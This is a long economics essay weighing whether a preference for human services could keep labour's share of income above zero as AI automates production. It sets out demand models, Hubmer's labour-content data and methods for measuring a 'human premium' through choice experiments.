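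Here *P* is the price of services relative to manufactured goods, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, and *C* is an index of real consumption. The number *ε* measures how strongly demand for services responds to income, on a scale where manufactured goods have the value 1. If *ε* is also 1, the last term disappears and only prices matter.

In one of their estimates for American households, *σ* is 0.26 and *ε* is 1.65. If a household starts by spending equal amounts on services and manufactured goods, the formula gives these results:

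| Change | Spending on services for each dollar spent on manufactured goods | Services' share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50 per cent |
| Services become twice as dear relative to manufactured goods | 1.67 | 63 per cent |
| Real consumption doubles | 1.40 | 58 per cent |
| Both | 2.33 | 70 per cent |

The American estimates come from a survey of household spending between 1999 and 2010. In their 2020 draft, Comin and colleagues report that when an average household's total spending rises by 10 per cent, its spending on food at home rises by 3.7 per cent, on manufactured goods by 8.3 per cent and on services by 12 per cent. Indian households, which spend about half their budgets on food, show a similar pattern. Comin and colleagues also studied employment in 39 countries since the Second World War, from Ethiopia to the United States.

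Older models assumed that income effects fade as people get richer. Comin and colleagues found little sign of this. Income effects were similar for households above and below the median income, and for richer and poorer countries. That helps Imas's argument, which relies on extrapolating to incomes far above today's.

But services become less of a luxury as they take up more of the budget. By the same estimates, their income elasticity in 2000 was 1.29 in Tanzania and only 1.04 in the Netherlands. This is partly because the income elasticities of everything a household buys, weighted by budget share, must average 1. Spending on a category that takes up most of the budget therefore can't grow much faster than the budget itself.

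### How much of the shift comes from income?

Imas cites an estimate that income effects explain over 75 per cent of structural change, the movement of work and spending between sectors. The figure comes from a 2019 version of the paper by Comin and colleagues. The 2020 draft lowers it to over 73 per cent, and the abstract of the final version replaces the number with "the bulk".

To get the 73 per cent, Comin and colleagues used their model to predict how the ratio of service jobs to manufacturing jobs changed within each country. Price changes alone accounted for 27 per cent of the predicted variation, and the researchers attributed the rest to income. For the ratio of farm jobs to manufacturing jobs, price changes accounted for only 2 per cent.

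These percentages are shares of the changes the model predicts, which are smaller than the actual changes. The variation in its predictions is 97 per cent of the actual variation for farming but only 57 per cent for services. The shares also depend on the model. Timo Boppart, who used a different demand formula and American data, found that prices and income contributed about equally. Comin and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to Boppart's formula, in which buyers respond less and less to the price of services as the economy grows. Income effects are clearly large, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "over 75 per cent".

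The evidence also concerns services in general, which in the American data include rent, electricity and television subscriptions as well as health care and restaurant meals. A family that moves to a bigger flat, for example, spends more on services but almost nothing more on human work.

### What rich households buy

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, comes closer to Imas's question by measuring how much labour goes into each purchase. Like the network-adjusted shares that Trammell cites, the measure counts wages along a product's whole supply chain. Hubmer calculated it from official American tables of what each industry buys from the others. The 2018 draft covers 373 goods and services and matches them to the spending of 91,894 households between 1980 and 2015.

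Suppose a household spends half its budget on housing, where labour receives 17 per cent of the price, and half on restaurant meals, where it receives 71 per cent. The labour content of its spending is 44 per cent. If a richer household spends a quarter of its budget on housing and the rest on restaurant meals, the labour content of its spending is about 58 per cent.

The supplement to Hubmer's article gives averages for 1982 to 2012:

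| Category | Labour's share of the price | Income elasticity | Share of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 17 per cent | 0.46 | 15.0 per cent |
| Utilities | 43 per cent | 0.70 | 3.0 per cent |
| Food, clothing and similar manufactured goods | 56 per cent | 0.44 | 9.8 per cent |
| Shops | 72 per cent | 0.74 | 10.8 per cent |
| Hotels and restaurants | 71 per cent | 1.68 | 6.0 per cent |
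| Health care and social assistance | 75 per cent | 1.35 | 17.2 per cent |
| Education | 79 per cent | 1.43 | 2.6 per cent |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 66 per cent | 1.97 | 1.1 per cent |

Luxuries tend to contain more labour than necessities, mainly because poorer households spend so much on housing, food and utilities. The labour content of spending is 6 to 8 percentage points higher for a household at the 90th percentile of income than for one at the 10th. If the whole country gets richer and people's tastes stay the same, spending should therefore shift towards labour-intensive goods and services.

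The relationship almost vanishes when the economy is divided only into manufacturing and services, because labour's average share is similar in both. The growth of services that Comin and colleagues explain therefore doesn't by itself raise the labour share, since the effect depends on which services people buy.

### Why the labour share still fell

Over the same period, from 1982 to 2007, the quality-adjusted price of machines and software fell by 6.3 per cent a year relative to consumer prices. Labour's share of the price fell most for goods whose production used the most equipment. Hubmer uses this pattern to estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is about 1.35, high enough for cheaper machines to reduce the labour share.

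The 2018 draft uses a model of the whole economy to separate these forces, in percentage points of the labour share:

| | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms replace labour with capital | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
| Richer buyers choose goods with more labour in them | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Buyers switch to goods that have become cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Total in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
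| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 | −6.6 |

Until the early 1980s, the income effect offset the loss in labour's share from machines replacing workers, which may be why the share looked constant for so long. Machine prices then began to fall faster, and the income effect offset less than half of the loss. The official labour share has fallen further since 2007, reaching record lows in 2026.

Direct measurements of consumer spending give similar results. Between 1982 and 2012, shifts in which goods people bought added 3.0 percentage points to labour's share of consumer spending, while the fall in labour's share within each good subtracted 8.5. Firms' spending on buildings and equipment didn't shift towards labour-intensive goods, and labour's share of that spending fell by 13.1 points. The income effect applies only to consumption, so it weakens if the owners of AI save most of their income and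 invest it in more machines.

Hubmer uses what richer people buy today to infer what people will buy as they get richer. Rich households might have different tastes, but also controlling for education and occupation weakened the link between income and the labour content of what households buy by only about a fifth. In reply to Imas, Trammell raises the harder problem that today's rich can choose only among today's goods, and inventors keep adding new ones.

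The size of the effect also limits how much it supports Imas's argument. If households at the 10th percentile came to spend like those at the 90th, the labour content of their purchases would rise by 6 to 8 points. That gain would be useful to workers, but small compared with what they would lose if machines could do nearly every task.

An industry's labour share doesn't show whether buyers want a person to do the work. Warehousing, couriers and the postal service have a labour share of 77 per cent, higher than restaurants, yet few customers care whether a person sorts their parcel. In Hubmer's model, the income effect equals the growth rate multiplied by the covariance between labour share and income elasticity, which measures how much more labour luxuries contain than necessities. If machines did all the work behind every purchase, every labour share would be zero, and so would the income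 effect. The effect could survive full automation only where buyers insist on a person, and the historical effect isn't evidence that they will, because it reflects only labour content.

Even a strong income effect would not help all workers equally. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that the sectors richer people favour employ many high-skilled and many low-skilled workers. Rising and more unequal incomes account for 42 per cent of the increase in high-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, and 210 per cent of the increase for low-skilled workers. The income effect alone would have raised low-skilled workers' relative wages by about twice as much as they rose, but other forces offset part of that gain.

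### Wanting what others lack

If people eventually had enough of everything, including human services, spending would stop shifting towards those services. Imas argues that the desire for things other people want has no such limit. The philosopher René Girard held that people want things because others want them, and Imas adds that they want them more when others can't have them. Someone who wants a better coat than the neighbours', for example, has to keep spending as the neighbours get richer. Imas therefore expects goods that offer exclusivity to have an especially high income elasticity.

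Human work seems scarce because a person's time is limited, while a machine's output looks endlessly reproducible. Imas gives the example of an expensive Armani suit. A factory could copy its cut and cloth, but buyers value the human work in it partly because that work is scarce. Imas and co-authors have also tested people's taste for exclusivity in experiments with art prints and other goods.

The desire to have more than others may well be insatiable, but it doesn't necessarily benefit workers. People can also compete over beachfront land, a low number plate or a limited run of machine-made watches. When a collector buys an old painting at auction, nearly all the money goes to the previous owner rather than to wages. Exclusivity supports the labour share only if buyers try to stand out by buying newly made human work. A nurse or a primary school teacher gives patients and pupils little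 to show off, so status is a weak explanation for demand in the largest occupations on Imas's list.

Imas uses the same argument to explain why craft work declined. Factories made chairs and shirts so cheaply that households on tight budgets gave up the handmade versions. Imas expects people to spend the savings on human work again once such goods cost almost nothing. The decline of craft work fits this argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that most people never cared much who made their goods.

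### If people always make the newest goods

Labour could keep a substantial share of income even if no buyer cared whether a person did the work. In Struck and Velic (2017), *Automation, New Technology, and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, demand keeps moving to more sophisticated goods as the economy develops. Workers make each new good first because the machines that could make it don't exist yet. When those machines arrive, workers move on to the next good.

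In the model, goods form a numbered ladder, and demand moves up one rung each period. In period 10, machines make good 10 and everything below it, while people make goods 11 and above. Good 10 has the largest weight in demand, and the weight shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each rung above or below it. Good 10 gets 46 per cent of the total weight, goods 9 and 11 get 17 per cent each, and goods 8 and 12 get 6 per cent each. If all goods cost the same for a given quality, people receive about 27 per cent of spending, the share that goes to goods 11 and above. In period 11, demand and the machines have both moved up one rung, so people still receive 27 per cent.

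The result holds only if the goods machines can make and the goods people demand move up the ladder at the same speed. If machines could make goods one rung higher, labour's share of income would be about 10 per cent at the same prices. If they could make goods three rungs higher, it would be a little over 1 per cent. Struck and Velic assume that people can do new tasks for a while before machines can.

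Struck and Velic's model also shows that new goods help workers if people are the first to make them, as has often been the case. If machines make them from the start, as Trammell expects, the goods harm workers by taking money away from human services.

### How large is the sector today?

Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in relational fields, who hold close to a third of all jobs. Trammell puts wages in the arts and recreation at under 0.6 per cent of GDP, and commented under Imas's essay that spending on human performers is still close to zero. The two shares differ partly because Imas counts jobs and Trammell counts pay, but mostly because they cover different kinds of work.

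Hubmer's averages make it possible to put both definitions on the same scale. Multiplying each category's share of consumer spending by its labour share, and taking consumer spending as two thirds of GDP, gives a rough figure for pay:

| Definition | Share of consumer spending | Labour's share of the price | Pay as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation only | 1.1 per cent | 66 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
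| Also education, health care, social assistance, hotels and restaurants | 26.9 per cent | 74 per cent | 13 per cent |

The narrow figure agrees with Trammell's. The broad figure is about 27 times as large, even though it leaves out state schools, which governments pay for. It includes workers the customer never meets, such as those who make a hospital's drugs or wash a restaurant's dishes.

Neither definition isolates the work that buyers want a person to do. Arts and recreation is too narrow, because many patients and parents also care who looks after them or their children. It also includes staff whom audiences would hardly miss, such as ticket sellers. The broad definition counts a hospital's billing clerk as relational because it counts the whole hospital as relational. If only a quarter of the pay in the broad group were for time spent with customers who wanted a person, relational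 pay would be about 3 per cent of GDP, which is several times Trammell's figure but a small share of workers' current earnings.

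## What could shrink the human share even if the preference is real?

People could really prefer a human doctor and still spend a shrinking share of their income on one. Trammell accepts the preference and asks what else people might want more, while Patel also worries about machines that buy only from other machines. Some of these rival uses of money would limit labour's share without driving it to zero, and a few could absorb nearly all spending.

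### New kinds of goods

Trammell's basic example fixes the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can give, but inventions could raise that limit. The Forethought essay gives the example of Mongolia in the year 1000, where people produce horses, cheese and yurts and very few sing for a living. Herders can become more productive until everyone has enough horses, but a song always takes the same amount of singing, so economists there might have predicted that songs would one day take nearly all spending. A thousand years later, songs' share of spending is still close to zero. Trammell thinks this is mostly because people invented things like cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

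Trammell puts this into a formula by letting the limit, *N*, change:

*u* = *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

When *N* is high, people tire of machine-made goods (*K*) more slowly. If human services (*L*) stay at 1, labour's share is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + *K*e^(−*K*/*N*)), which gives these results:

| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Limit on the satisfaction they can give (*N*) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
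| 10 | 10 | 9 per cent |
| 50 | 10 | 52 per cent |
| 50 | 50 | 2 per cent |
| 1,000 | 100 | 89 per cent |
| 1,000 | 178 | 9 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |

A fivefold increase in machine-made goods raises labour's share from 9 to 52 per cent if nobody invents anything new, but cuts it to 2 per cent if the limit also rises fivefold. Invention can hurt workers even if it grows more slowly than production. When machine-made goods multiply by 100, a rise in the limit of about 18-fold is enough to hold labour's share at 9 per cent, while a tenfold rise gives labour 89 per cent. The outcome is therefore very sensitive to the speed of invention, and economists have no direct way to measure *N*.

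In a fuller version of the formula, some capital does the research that raises *N*. More of the old goods can't make up for a lack of new ones, so if inventions get harder to find, research could take a growing share of income. American spending on research and development has risen from under 1 per cent of GDP before 1950 to 3.5 per cent. Much of that money now pays human researchers, but it would become capital income if AI did the research.

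A popular product can lose market share even when its maker controls the supply, as Coca-Cola did. The original Coke had over 50 per cent of American soda sales in 1940. In 2025 it had 18.5 per cent of the volume, according to Beverage Digest figures in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The company could restrict supply to keep the price up, much as a union of every worker in the country could restrict labour. But a higher price for Coke makes it more profitable to invent another drink, and rivals kept doing so. Trammell concludes that being the genuine article is weak protection for both drinks and people.

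The soda figures also give Imas's argument some support. After 85 years of new competitors, the original Coke still sells more than twice as much as the runner-up, Dr Pepper. A labour share of 18.5 per cent would be far below today's level but well above zero.

A more serious weakness is that people also made the rival drinks. Trammell also points out that the film *The Da Vinci Code* earned more in cinemas than the *Mona Lisa* is worth (about 1.2 billion dollars against 900 million, in today's money), but actors and crews made the film. These cases show new goods displacing old ones, not machines displacing people.

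#### What today's rich can tell us

Imas, who blames tight budgets for the decline of craft work, adds in the comments under *What will be scarce?* that the medieval rich couldn't choose between handmade goods and good automated substitutes. Today's rich have that choice and still lean towards human work, so Imas expects many of the new goods to involve human work too.

Trammell replied that the rich of any period buy more human services only because nobody has yet invented the goods they would rather have. An American living on 40,000 dollars a year is much richer than people were in medieval England, but an economist couldn't have predicted that American's budget by studying someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income. Trammell suspects that today's middle class spends a smaller share of its budget on human services than the medieval rich did. On this point Trammell seems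 right, and billionaires' spending is a poor guide to what people would buy after a century of inventions by AI.

Imas's better reply is that singers are the wrong group to count. Trammell conceded that if medicine and coffee shops are partly relational, the relational share may have risen a lot over time. But during those centuries, only people could nurse the sick or teach a class. The records of singers and nurses suggest opposite futures, and both come from economies in which machines could not do the job.

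People can also invent new human services. One reader of Imas's essay mentioned death doulas, who keep a dying person company. Trammell answers in a footnote that the human body and mind limit the range of such services, while superintelligent machines could make a practically unlimited range of things.

#### The case of computing

Computing is an example of how spending on machines can move either way. Trammell told Patel that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing power, can be read pessimistically, as the value of a computation halving every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. Patel cited the economist Chad Jones's finding that computing's share of the economy has shrunk even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold.

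AI then gave computers a new use. According to Patel, an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP. Trammell expects this pattern from invention in general. But a few years of heavy investment can't show that the pattern will last, and the earlier decades of computing fit the opposite view.

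### Hours in the day

Human company takes time, and nobody has more than 24 hours a day. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1965 that the time many activities take is worth more than the money spent on them. Trammell would pay not to watch most films, even some mildly enjoyable ones. Many people already prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber, and Trammell thinks rich people with this preference wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free.

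In Trammell's formula for this objection, *L* is the fraction of time that a consumer spends on human services, and *N* measures the quality of what machines offer:

*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + *L*.

A consumer who spends all their time on human services gets a satisfaction of 1. Suppose *N* is 2. When *K* is 0.5, spending all that time on machine-made experiences gives a satisfaction of 0.79, so the consumer prefers human services and would pay for them. When *K* is 1, machine-made experiences give 1.26, and the consumer would stop using human services even if they were free.

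New goods reduce what people will pay for a human service, though scarcity can still push the price up. But someone who would rather spend the hour on something else won't pay for the service, however rich they are and however few people offer it.

Trammell's formula makes the choice all or nothing because every hour with a person is worth the same. But the first hour is usually worth more than the tenth. Suppose a pupil values a first weekly hour with a piano teacher at 20 dollars, a second at 15, a third at 10 and a fourth at 5. If the best alternative is worth 8 dollars an hour, the pupil keeps three hours and would pay up to 12, 7 and 2 dollars for them, or 21 dollars in all. If machines raise the value of the alternative to 18 dollars an hour, the pupil keeps one hour and would pay at most 2 dollars for it, and at 25 dollars the pupil keeps none.

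The same reasoning applies to appetite, physical stamina and space at home. A meal by a human cook replaces a healthier and tastier machine-made one, and a handmade table takes up space that a better machine-made table could fill.

Trammell cites Yanagimoto (2026), who argues that birth rates may be falling largely because raising children takes time. On this account, raising a child is about as much fun as it ever was, but other uses of time keep improving, so subsidies change little. The fall has many other possible causes, but if the argument is right, better alternatives can crowd out even relationships that people value deeply.

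#### Replies to the time objection

The taxi example is an easy case for Trammell, because few passengers want the driver's company. One reader objected that a tantra workshop led by a robot isn't a tantra workshop at all. But even if no robot can imitate the workshop, Trammell's argument still holds if people would rather do something else with the evening.

A better reply is that much human work takes no extra time from the buyer. A patient spends fifteen minutes hearing a diagnosis whether a doctor or software explains it. A nurse looks after someone who has to be in bed anyway, and a handmade shirt takes no more of the buyer's time than a factory-made one. Buyers' limited time seriously restricts demand for entertainers and guides, but it restricts demand for care work much less, and care work employs far more people.

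Trammell considers a cheaper option, in which a person adds one trivial step to a machine-made product. He doubts that many buyers would value a sweater more for a single human stitch, or a meal more because a person added a pinch of salt. Even if they did, the person adding the stitch would earn very little for it.

Better machines can also free up time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) models how households divide their time online between leisure and chores. If an activity is a "leisure luxury", people spend more time on it when it improves. If it is a necessity, they soon have enough of it and spend the time on something else. Better games could therefore leave people less time for piano lessons, while software that pays bills faster could leave them more. People who no longer had jobs would have much more free time, but they might spend it with friends and family, which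 generates no wages.

People may also choose the machine without preferring it. Meaning Alignment's *Baumol's Sawdust* compares a therapist who charges $200 a session with an app that costs $10 a month. Users of the app feel some progress and may never find out what good therapy would have added. If so, today's choices overstate how much people like the substitutes. The therapist loses the income either way, so this is a stronger objection to Trammell's account of what people want than to his forecast for the labour share.

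### Land, lawsuits and armies

Other things besides human services will stay scarce. The Forethought essay lists natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals, patented products and clear flight paths for private jets. If ordinary goods became almost free, people would divide their budgets among whatever was still scarce. If people spent 3 dollars on land, minerals and artefacts for every dollar they spent on human services, labour would get at most 25 per cent of that spending.

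Scarce resources account for little spending now. Mining is 1.2 per cent of American GDP, but Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation are only 1.1 per cent. Scarce resources would cap labour's share, but would push it towards zero only if people kept shifting more of their budgets to them.

Contests absorb money differently, because each side is trying to have more than its opponent. Suppose two companies fight over a patent worth 1 million dollars, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work in the case. If both spend 250,000 dollars, neither gains by changing its budget, because an extra dollar of legal work adds a dollar to its expected winnings. If AI then makes legal work 100 times cheaper, each company buys 100 times as much and still spends 250,000 dollars. Together they spend half the patent's value on the fight, whatever the price of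 legal work.

Trammell also counts hacking, marketing, evangelism, beauty products and military equipment as contest goods, and allows for different outcomes. In the patent case, machines would take a steady share of income. If the evidence decides a lawsuit once both sides have argued enough, extra legal work is useless and its share of spending falls. If the largest army nearly always wins, each government has a reason to keep outspending the others, and the military share can rise until it squeezes out almost everything else. Governments can agree to limit weapons, though each has a reason to cheat.

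### Wants without a limit

Most people would eventually have enough cars, but some aims can never be fully met. Trammell's main example is a total utilitarian, someone who wants as much total happiness in the universe as possible and would pay to create ever more happy artificial minds. Suppose she values the minds that one unit of machine-made goods can create at 0.01 units of her own satisfaction. In Trammell's basic example, she would stop buying machine-made goods for herself once another unit added less than 0.01 to her satisfaction, and give the rest away to create minds. A unit of machine-made goods would then never be worth less than 0.01 to her, however many there were.

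| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Labour share without philanthropy | Labour share with philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost 100 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 1,000 | Almost 100 per cent | 3.5 per cent |
| 10,000 | Almost 100 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

A longer life could be another want without a limit, but only for very patient people. Someone who gives each year 2 per cent less weight than the year before would get about 86 per cent of the value of living for ever from the next 100 years.

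Few people are total utilitarians, but people who always want more capital save more than others, and their savings compound. Suppose one family starts with 1 per cent of all wealth and its fortune grows by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent. The family would own about 31 per cent of all wealth after 50 years and 95 per cent after 100. Production would then depend mostly on what that family wanted.

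Imas told Patel that this hasn't happened because the rich die, and many of them gave money away to build libraries. If people had enough of what machines make, returns on investment would fall, and the rich would have less reason to save. Trammell said that heirs and foundations have dispersed past fortunes, but that people who live much longer could keep theirs. Patel added that a trust could keep reinvesting after its founder's death, and that investors can now buy a share of the whole stock market, which John D. Rockefeller's heirs could not easily do.

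Imas thought a wish to accumulate for its own sake is unusual, but granted that Patel's conclusion follows for people who have it. The answer to whether a few such people could be enough was "I have nothing to say about that." This objection relies less than any of the others on what most people want, so surveys of ordinary consumers can't refute it. But it assumes a century without heavy taxes on wealth, ruinous wars or bad investments.

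### Status through ownership

Imas expects rivalry over status to support human work, but Trammell replies that people can also win status by owning things. Rich people buy sports teams, racehorses, newspapers and famous restaurants, often accepting lower returns. Trammell sees some of the same motive in Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Jeff Bezos's founding of the rocket company Blue Origin.

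Whether people compete by hiring an entourage or by owning companies affects who is rich later. An entourage has to be paid every year, whereas a company may earn money. People who compete by owning companies will therefore tend to become richer than those who compete by hiring, and their tastes will have more influence on how money is used. In the extreme case, two people competing to have the largest fortune could drive capital's share of income to 100 per cent once machines can build machines without human help.

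Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and once hired dancers for his wife's birthday, but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which uses its profits to build data centres. Imas thinks people like this accumulate wealth to be admired, and eventually spend it.

Several of Trammell's own examples employ people. A sports team needs players, and fans would probably lose interest if robots replaced them, so owning a football club involves hiring people far more than owning a data centre does. The effect on wages depends on which assets the rich admire, and that could change within a generation.

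### A machine economy that trades with itself

Patel imagines an economy in which machines build factories, do research and make other machines. People buy some of the output, but the machines buy nothing from people. Suppose people spend 500 billion dollars a year on human services and 500 billion on machine-made goods, while firms spend 1,000 billion on new machines made by other machines. If workers receive the whole price of human services, labour's share is 25 per cent. If spending on new machines grows to 99,000 billion and nothing else changes, the share falls to 0.5 per cent, even though people like human services as much as before and buy just as many.

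The human share shrinks because the people who own the machines choose to reinvest their profits, so Patel's argument depends on owners who keep saving however rich they become. The machines' lack of taste for human services doesn't shrink the share by itself, since the owners could spend those profits on tutors and nurses.

The human share could shrink if AI systems come to own themselves and spend their own money. Imas saw no reason to expect an AI with wants of its own to prefer dealing with humans. Trammell noted that GDP includes only final consumption and investment, so it is unclear how it would count a self-owning probe that copies itself from star to star. The labour share could look high on the usual definition while machines controlled most resources.

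### Near zero, small or concentrated

Trammell expects the share to approach zero, but says that two other outcomes would be almost as bad for people who worry about inequality. The share could settle below 5 per cent, or it could stay higher only because a few stars earn so much. Suppose an economy has an income of 1,000 trillion dollars a year and 100 million workers:

| Labour share | Division of pay | Typical worker's pay | Share of national income without the stars |
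|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Equal | 500,000 dollars | 5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 1,000 stars earn four fifths of it | 100,000 dollars | 1 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | Equal | 1,000 dollars | 0.01 per cent |

In the second row each star earns 40 billion dollars a year. The official labour share would be the same as in the first row, and nobody could tell the two economies apart without data on individual pay.

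Trammell compares musicians with horses. Breeders still raise racehorses, but there are far fewer horses than when people needed them for transport. Wages may likewise fall for all but a few exceptional performers. One reader replied that physical therapists, coaches, teachers and sex workers would be too numerous to dismiss as a few exceptions.

Income can also become concentrated because few jobs are left. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates the fall in total labour income near full automation into a fall in the number of jobs and a fall in pay per job. If most of the fall comes from fewer jobs, the remaining workers could still earn a good living while everyone else relied on savings or the state. The labour share alone doesn't distinguish this economy from one in which everyone works for very little.

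In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht objects to planning for a labour share of exactly zero, which he calls a knife-edge. Before reaching that point, an economy has to pass through a period in which people and machines both contribute and many prices adjust at once. Albrecht argues that taxing capital during that period, as Trammell and Patel propose, would hurt workers. A tax designed for an economy without workers could therefore do harm if labour's share settled at 5 or 10 per cent.

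## Which measurements would test the claim?

Trammell and Imas disagree mostly about how buyers will behave, and nobody has the data to settle it. In the interview with Patel, Imas called for a "Manhattan Project for data" and suggested starting with what people would pay for a service that machines perform entirely and for the same service with one task left to a person. For a doctor's visit, researchers would describe one version in which software explains the diagnosis and another in which a doctor does. The difference between what people would pay for each is the human premium for that task. Imas said that without such data nobody can tell which jobs are relational.

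### The quantities the models need

An average premium would be a good start, but the models depend on several other numbers:

| Quantity | Question about the doctor's visit | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Premium for each task | How much more would patients pay if a doctor explained the diagnosis? And if a doctor filled in the insurance form? | It shows which tasks could stay human |
| Spread across buyers | How many patients would pay nothing extra, and how many would pay 100 dollars? | It determines how many keep the doctor as the price rises |
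| Response to price | What would patients do if the doctor's time cost 10 or 100 times as much as the software? | It shows whether spending on people rises or falls as machines get cheaper |
| Response to income | Would the same patients pay more if they were twice as rich? | It shows whether economic growth helps human workers |
| Human time per purchase | Are fifteen minutes worth much more than five? | It determines how much paid work the premium supports |
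| Who receives the premium | How much of the extra price reaches the doctor? | Only the doctor's pay counts towards the labour share |
| Response to new goods | Would patients still pay after better machine services appeared? | Trammell's forecast depends on it |

The premium for a human may be negative for some tasks. *Human or Robot?* (2025) describes research by Holthöwer and Van Doorn, who found that customers prefer a robot when buying something embarrassing, such as medicine for a sexual disease, because they feel less judged. A question about "a human doctor" in general would mix such tasks with those where patients want company.

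The premium may also depend very little on how long the person spends, as in Trammell's extreme example of a sweater with a single human stitch. Suppose patients would pay 25 dollars extra for five minutes with a doctor and 30 dollars extra for fifteen, and the doctor's time costs the clinic 200 dollars an hour. The clinic could profitably offer five minutes, which cost it about 17 dollars, but not fifteen, which cost 50 dollars. Patients would still see a doctor, but doctors would earn a third as much per visit as for a fifteen-minute one.

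### Choice experiments

Imas proposed a conjoint analysis, or discrete-choice experiment. Researchers pick the features of an offer, such as who explains the diagnosis, how accurate it is, how long patients wait and what they pay. They vary these features at random to create many offers. Each respondent repeatedly chooses one offer from a new set of two or three. The researchers then estimate how much each feature, and each extra dollar, changes the chance that people pick an offer.

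Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, give a good template. About 5,000 American adults each make ten choices between AI assistants that differ in provider, performance, conditions of access and monthly fee. Respondents can also choose "None", which shows when an offer is too expensive or too poor to be worth buying. But the survey gives these choices only to people who have used AI assistants or are interested in them. In a study of the human premium, a similar filter would leave out many of the people most attached to human service.

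#### A worked example

Most of these studies use a logit model, which gives each offer a score and turns the difference between scores into a probability. Suppose having a person adds 1.2 to an offer's score and each dollar subtracts 0.04. A person is then worth 1.2 / 0.04, or 30 dollars, to the average buyer. If the version with a person costs *d* dollars more, the share of buyers who choose it is

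share = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.2 − 0.04*d*))).

If the person costs 50 dollars more, the score difference is 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, and 31 per cent of buyers choose the person. If the person costs 10 dollars more, the difference is +0.8, and 69 per cent choose the person. At 30 dollars more, buyers split evenly. Even if the person costs nothing extra, 23 per cent choose the software.

The same method can measure how the premium changes with income. If each dollar subtracts only 0.02 from the score for households with twice the income, their average premium is 60 dollars. Researchers can also vary the number of minutes with the doctor.

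#### What a few prices cannot show

Answers at 10 and 50 dollars are weak evidence about choices at much higher prices. The table compares the logit above with a version that uses the logarithm of the extra cost, in which each 1 per cent rise in that cost lowers the odds of choosing the person by about 1 per cent. Both versions match those answers exactly.

| Extra cost of the person | Share choosing the person, ordinary logit | Extra spending per 100 buyers | Share choosing the person, logarithmic version | Extra spending per 100 buyers |
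|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 69 per cent | 690 | 69 per cent | 690 |
| 50 dollars | 31 per cent | 1,550 | 31 per cent | 1,550 |
| 100 dollars | 6 per cent | 570 | 18 per cent | 1,840 |
| 500 dollars | Almost none | Almost 0 | 4.4 per cent | 2,180 |
| 5,000 dollars | Almost none | Almost 0 | 0.5 per cent | 2,300 |

Spending on people disappears in the ordinary logit but keeps rising slowly in the logarithmic version. Unless the experiment includes very high prices, the researcher's choice of formula would decide the answer to Imas and Trammell's question.

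Simply raising the doctor's price to 5,000 dollars would mislead too, because it would make respondents feel poor. In the models, human time becomes relatively expensive mainly because machine-made goods become cheap, so people have plenty of them. A better question would ask respondents to imagine that almost everything machines make costs a hundredth of today's price, and to divide their budget between those goods and human services. People may find that hard to imagine, so their answers would be less reliable than answers about familiar prices.

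#### Biases in choice experiments

In a choice experiment, a respondent who clicks at random looks like someone with unusual tastes. This exaggerates the spread of premiums for a human doctor, and that spread determines how many people stay with the doctor at high prices. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reviewed 28 choice experiments on AI in health care in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*. Twenty examined how tastes differ between respondents, but only one checked whether some people choose more randomly than others. Eight of the 27 studies estimated what a feature is worth in money, and about half explained how they randomised the questions.

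How widely an experiment varies each feature also affects how important that feature appears. Zhang and colleagues point to an experiment that varied waiting time only between 0 and 30 minutes but accuracy between 60 and 100 per cent, so accuracy was bound to look more important. Likewise, an experiment that compared software with one minute of a doctor's time might find a small premium for the doctor and miss a large one for a proper conversation.

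The unit of measurement can also matter. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) varies human involvement and the error rate separately, as a test of Imas's claim would need to. A right of appeal raised a hiring process's chance of being chosen by 2.5 percentage points more when a human was involved than when AI decided alone. In a logit model the difference was not statistically significant, because a logit measures changes in odds. Rises from 50 to 60 per cent and from 80 to about 86 per cent both multiply the odds by 1.5, although the first is ten points and the second about six.

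Many researchers report only the average change in an offer's chance of being chosen. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) traces this measure, the average marginal component effect, to Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto. If including a person raises an offer's chance by 12 percentage points, we still need to know how many points each extra dollar takes away to calculate the premium.

Survey answers also agree only partly with behaviour. *LifeVal* (2026) compares what people say they would pay for AI help with measures such as household spending and wages. For legal services, it uses lawyers' pay and household spending on legal fees. These measures account for only about 40 per cent of the variation in the survey's rankings. The gap may come from unreliable answers, but household spending is also an imperfect check because it combines goods with services.

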